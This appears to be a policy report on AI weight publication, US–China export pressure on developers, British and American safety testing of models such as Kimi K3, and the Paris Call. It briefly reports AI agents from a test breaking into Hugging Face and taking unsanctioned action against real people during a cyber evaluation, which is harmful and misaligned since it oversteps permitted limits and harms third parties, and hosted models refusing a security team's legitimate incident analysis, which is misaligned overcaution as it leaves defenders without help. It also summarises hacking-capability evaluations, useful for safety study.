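Commey assumes that the waiting times are exponential: a group's chance of finding a substitute next month does not depend on how long it has been looking. The chance that it still has none after t years is then e^(−λt). Publishing the weights helps a group only if it would otherwise still be waiting, so the expected gain is

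q × e^(−λt).

Over the whole future, a group's expected access under withholding, in discounted years, is

λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)].

This grows with λ, which gives the model's main condition: withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λ_S > λ_D.

Commey's illustrative values are λ_S = 0.95 and λ_D = 0.70, which mean average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Setting q to 1 for everyone and adding two extreme cases gives these results after one year:

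| User | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Gain if the laboratory publishes |
|---|---|---|
| State agency that already has a comparable model | 100% | 0 |
| Sophisticated adversary | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defender | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual attacker with no other source | 0% | 1.00 |

Withholding delays only users who lack a substitute, so the state agency loses nothing. The average defender loses more than the average sophisticated adversary. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, defenders get 1.90 discounted years of access under withholding and adversaries get 2.09, compared with 2.86 for everyone under immediate publication.

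The best argument for withholding is that casual attackers gain the most from publication. The order of the two middle rows can also change. After one year, sophisticated adversaries gain more than defenders if the model is at least 1.3 times as useful to them, or if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do.

Commey therefore does not conclude that laboratories should publish. The full analysis also accounts for casual misuse, the benefits of open access and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. With the illustrative values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the AI model first and publish it after 1.72 years. Publishing immediately with safeguards ranks second, permanent control third and publishing with minimal restrictions last. But each of the four policies is best for some values, and the share of cases in which permanent control is best rises from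 8 to 32 per cent as Commey widens the range of assumptions.

A head start for defenders also has to be long enough for them to put protections in place. If that takes them about five months on average, they have a 72 per cent chance of finishing before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights are released. If it takes them two years and adversaries need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Anthropic's early access programme for Mythos 5 faces the same problem, although Anthropic does not plan to release the weights publicly when the programme ends.

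Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured these rates. The assumption that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently is also doubtful. Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If most substitutes are released publicly, both groups can download them on the same day, and much of the difference between λ_S and λ_D disappears. The remaining difference depends largely on who has the hardware and staff to run the models, and a state agency probably still has more of both than a hospital.

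In one incident that month, AI agents from an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Its security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial hosted models it tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Commey cautions that a single case cannot show how often this happens. But if the US government had already restricted Chinese open-weight models, as officials were considering at the time, the team might have had to find another model during the emergency.

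## How developers responded and what each response cost

Hugging Face's security team could fall back on GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published the model's weights. Publishing weights is one of six ways developers have dealt with pressure from the two governments, although Chinese developers also had commercial reasons to publish. The table gives one example of each of the six.

| Response | Example | What it protected | What it cost |
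|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Its chance to sell both models again soon | About 18 days of sales of its two newest models, and promises of early access for officials |
| Go to court | Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designations | Most of its business outside the Pentagon | Months of uncertainty, and an appeals court ruling that reads the Pentagon's powers broadly |
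| Bar the other bloc's customers | Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned companies in September 2025 | Some control over who uses Claude | Several hundred million dollars in revenue |
| Move abroad | Manus left China for Singapore in 2025 | Access to American investors, for a time | The sale to Meta, and some customers' stored work |
| Publish weights | Moonshot released Kimi K3 | Use of the model abroad, whatever either government decides | Some of the income it could have earned as the only host |
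| Build on two supply chains | DeepSeek works with both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips | Its ability to run models without new American chips | Extra engineering for a second, less proven kind of chip |

Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department while it was suing the Pentagon, probably because waiting for a court would have hurt it more in the Commerce dispute. The Commerce order stopped sales of its best product within hours, and talks brought the product back in less than three weeks. The California court took more than five months to reach a final ruling in the Pentagon case, but Claude stayed on the market during that time.

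Some of these responses are much easier to reverse than others. Anthropic could readmit Chinese-owned customers at any time, but Moonshot can't recall the weights that, according to TechInformed, it published under a custom licence. Being able to reverse a decision is valuable when Washington can ban a chip in April and allow it again in July.

Anthropic's compliance also hurt its customers, who lost a model they had built products on and had no say in the decision. Many had already begun to worry about losing access before June. IAPP cites a Wired article on dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations that were leaving large American technology companies, or planning to, because they feared a "kill switch".

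### Chips, customers, owners and staff

Developers could not choose freely among the six responses. Their options depended on where their chips, customers, owners and staff were.

Access to chips mattered most for companies that train large models. G42 gave up its Chinese business because it could not get comparable chips elsewhere. Publishing K3 did not protect Moonshot's training runs in rented data centres. Huawei, DeepSeek's second supplier, helps it more with running models than with training them, at least until DeepSeek's V5 model shows how well Huawei's processors handle training.

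How a developer delivers its model matters as much as where its customers live, because a government can order a company to cut off existing users only if the company hosts the model for them.

Who owns a company and where it is incorporated largely determine which government can give it orders and which courts can protect it. Anthropic, an American company, could sue the US government under the First Amendment and won one of its two cases, while Manus had no court to appeal to in China.

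The citizenship of a company's founders and staff limits its options even after it moves. Manus moved its headquarters within months, but its founders were still Chinese citizens, and Beijing could summon them. The June order caused a similar problem in the United States, where Anthropic's engineers on work visas lost access to the company's models.

### Why it is hard to stay neutral

A simple model illustrates why a company that sells to both blocs may end up choosing one. The numbers are invented. The company earns 60 at home and 40 abroad, and each government fines it for its ties to the other side. If h is the home government's fine and f the foreign government's, the company's two main choices pay

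- serving both markets: 100 − h − f
- serving the home market alone: 60

The company therefore stays neutral only while h + f is less than 40, the value of the smaller market. If each government fines it 15, it earns 70 from serving both markets, so it stays in both. If each raises its fine to 25, the company earns only 50 from serving both, so it withdraws to its home market. One fine of 25 alone would not have made it withdraw, because it would still have earned 75.

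The company never chooses to serve only the foreign market, because that pays just 40, so the foreign government cannot win it over with fines. A higher foreign fine can only drive the company away. A government with the smaller market does better to threaten something other than lost sales, as China did with rare earth magnets in 2025.

The model may also partly explain why Anthropic could afford to bar Chinese-owned customers before any law required it. When the foreign market is a small part of a company's business, even modest fines, or the expectation of them, outweigh the revenue from that market. Anthropic also gave security reasons and wanted to make distillation harder.

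The model's biggest omission is a supply that only one side can provide. Suppose the company's best chips come from the foreign country, and without them it could earn only 30 at home. If it had to choose, it would now choose the foreign market, where it could earn 40, even though its home market is larger. Control over chips can therefore outweigh a large market, which helps explain why Washington got so much from G42.

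A fine is also milder than what the two governments did. Lutnick's June order was closer to a ban on the whole foreign market, including allies, and gave Anthropic no warning that would have let it weigh its options. Manus had made the choice that seemed most profitable, and Beijing reversed it. The model also assumes fixed fines, but in practice one government may raise its fine because the other has.

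### British testers and American models

Splitting the industry into blocs also affects the people who test models for dangers. For years, Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested American models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. The British government was among the testers that tried to get past Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

The June order made no exception for such testers. American export rules count foreign governments and their agencies as foreign persons, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to let AISI examine the repaired safeguards. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, did examine them. IAPP quotes Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, as saying that British researchers had been studying the model and no longer could. Carns did not say whether he meant AISI. Anthropic had switched the models off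 for everyone, so AISI presumably lost access too, but for less than three weeks and after it had done its main tests.

The problems that began in September lasted longer, and no published order required them. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although American organisations had tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AISI had never before been left out of testing ahead of an Anthropic release. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. But at about the same time, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release.

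Later that month the press reported that AISI would not get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House had reportedly asked both companies to hold the models back until American officials had reviewed them. AISI said in a published letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

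In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models". He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear from his statement whether OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed giving AISI access to their newest models. He was confident about future access but told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

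There is a reasonable case for letting American officials test a model first. Testers often work with its safeguards switched off, and a government that fears what the model can do may want to know more before sending it abroad. Testing also carries risks. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". ITPro reports that the model was Mythos 5.

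But the same incident also supports having more than one tester, since AISI found and published behaviour that matters to every user of such a model. A short delay while the US government finishes its review would do little harm, but if the delay lasts past the release, AISI can only report faults in a model that customers are already using.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, two months before these difficulties. They published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after the model's release. Both tests were about hacking.

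The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model must write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do something the software's makers did not intend. Models earn credit for intermediate stages. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. K3 never reached the last stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

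The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. With a limit of 100 million tokens, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, compared with 17 for K3 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

The two agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route for the attack.

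The comparison with American models has further limits:

- The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.
- The way Moonshot hosted K3 allowed only a selection of the usual tests. The estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those for other models.
- K3 completed the simulated attack once, but in only ten attempts. A model that really succeeded 30 per cent of the time would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 per cent of the time.

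The exploit results are firmer evidence of a gap. K3 reached the last stage on none of the 41 tasks. If it had an independent 10 per cent chance on each, the probability of missing all 41 would be 0.9^41, or about 1.3 per cent. K3 was clearly behind the best American models at the hardest part of the work, although its exact success rate against a whole network is uncertain.

Moonshot has published the weights of K3, the leading Chinese open model, so in September British testers could study it more freely than they could study Mythos 5.1, which came from a company in an allied country.

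### Contacts on safety between the blocs

Chinese and Western developers have limited public contact on safety. Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, was among the first signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. The call's *Individual Signatories* lists him alongside the heads of Western safety groups such as FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His signature shows that a leading Chinese developer is willing to endorse such limits publicly, but it does not commit Z.ai to sharing test results or incident reports.

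Disputes between Chinese and Western developers make closer cooperation difficult. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using false accounts to distil Claude, and it bars Chinese-owned companies from its services. A safety team at Z.ai or Alibaba therefore cannot openly test Claude, while Anthropic's researchers can download GLM or Qwen. A Western laboratory would also have to consider whether discussing its safeguards in detail would break American export law or help a competitor remove them.

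Western developers have mostly proposed cooperation among democracies. At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an "international forum" to set globally accepted standards for testing, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere wanted the G7 to produce the world's two most capable AIs and push China into third place. Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

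The G7 governments discussed sharing reports of incidents. The reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process had been updated only in May, but the leaders' final texts did not mention the process, Brookings notes. A month later, President Xi Jinping promoted China's own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, at a conference in Shanghai. He called for AI to stay under human control, an aim few Western governments would dispute.

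Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that both governments focus on who may have AI models and neglect what the models do. It points out that the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face were American and ran on American chips in an American data centre, so no ban on Chinese models would have prevented it. The argument is convincing for accidents like this one but weaker for deliberate misuse, where who has the model matters a great deal. Accidents are therefore the more promising subject for cooperation between the blocs, because a developer can warn others about a failure without giving them its weights.

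### The Paris Call

The latest attempt at wider cooperation is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that also signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the list includes no Chinese developer.

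The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, drawing on existing ones (Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026)). They agreed to focus particularly on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and on loss of control over AI systems. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes several more concrete promises. Non-sensitive results will go into a public collection in a standard format. Developers will let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and build in ways to shut them down. Governments will set up confidential whistleblower channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

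These promises are loose. They call for outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was too weak. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says nobody has yet explained how the signatories will enforce it.

Another weakness of the Paris Call is that eight of the ten companies that signed it have their headquarters in countries that did not. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but the only signatories from either country were two companies, Synthesia and Sakana. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part. OpenAI and Anthropic have now promised to let independent experts evaluate their models, two months after the White House reportedly asked them to keep new models from British testers. The Paris Call gives the two companies no legal ground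 for refusing if the White House asks again.
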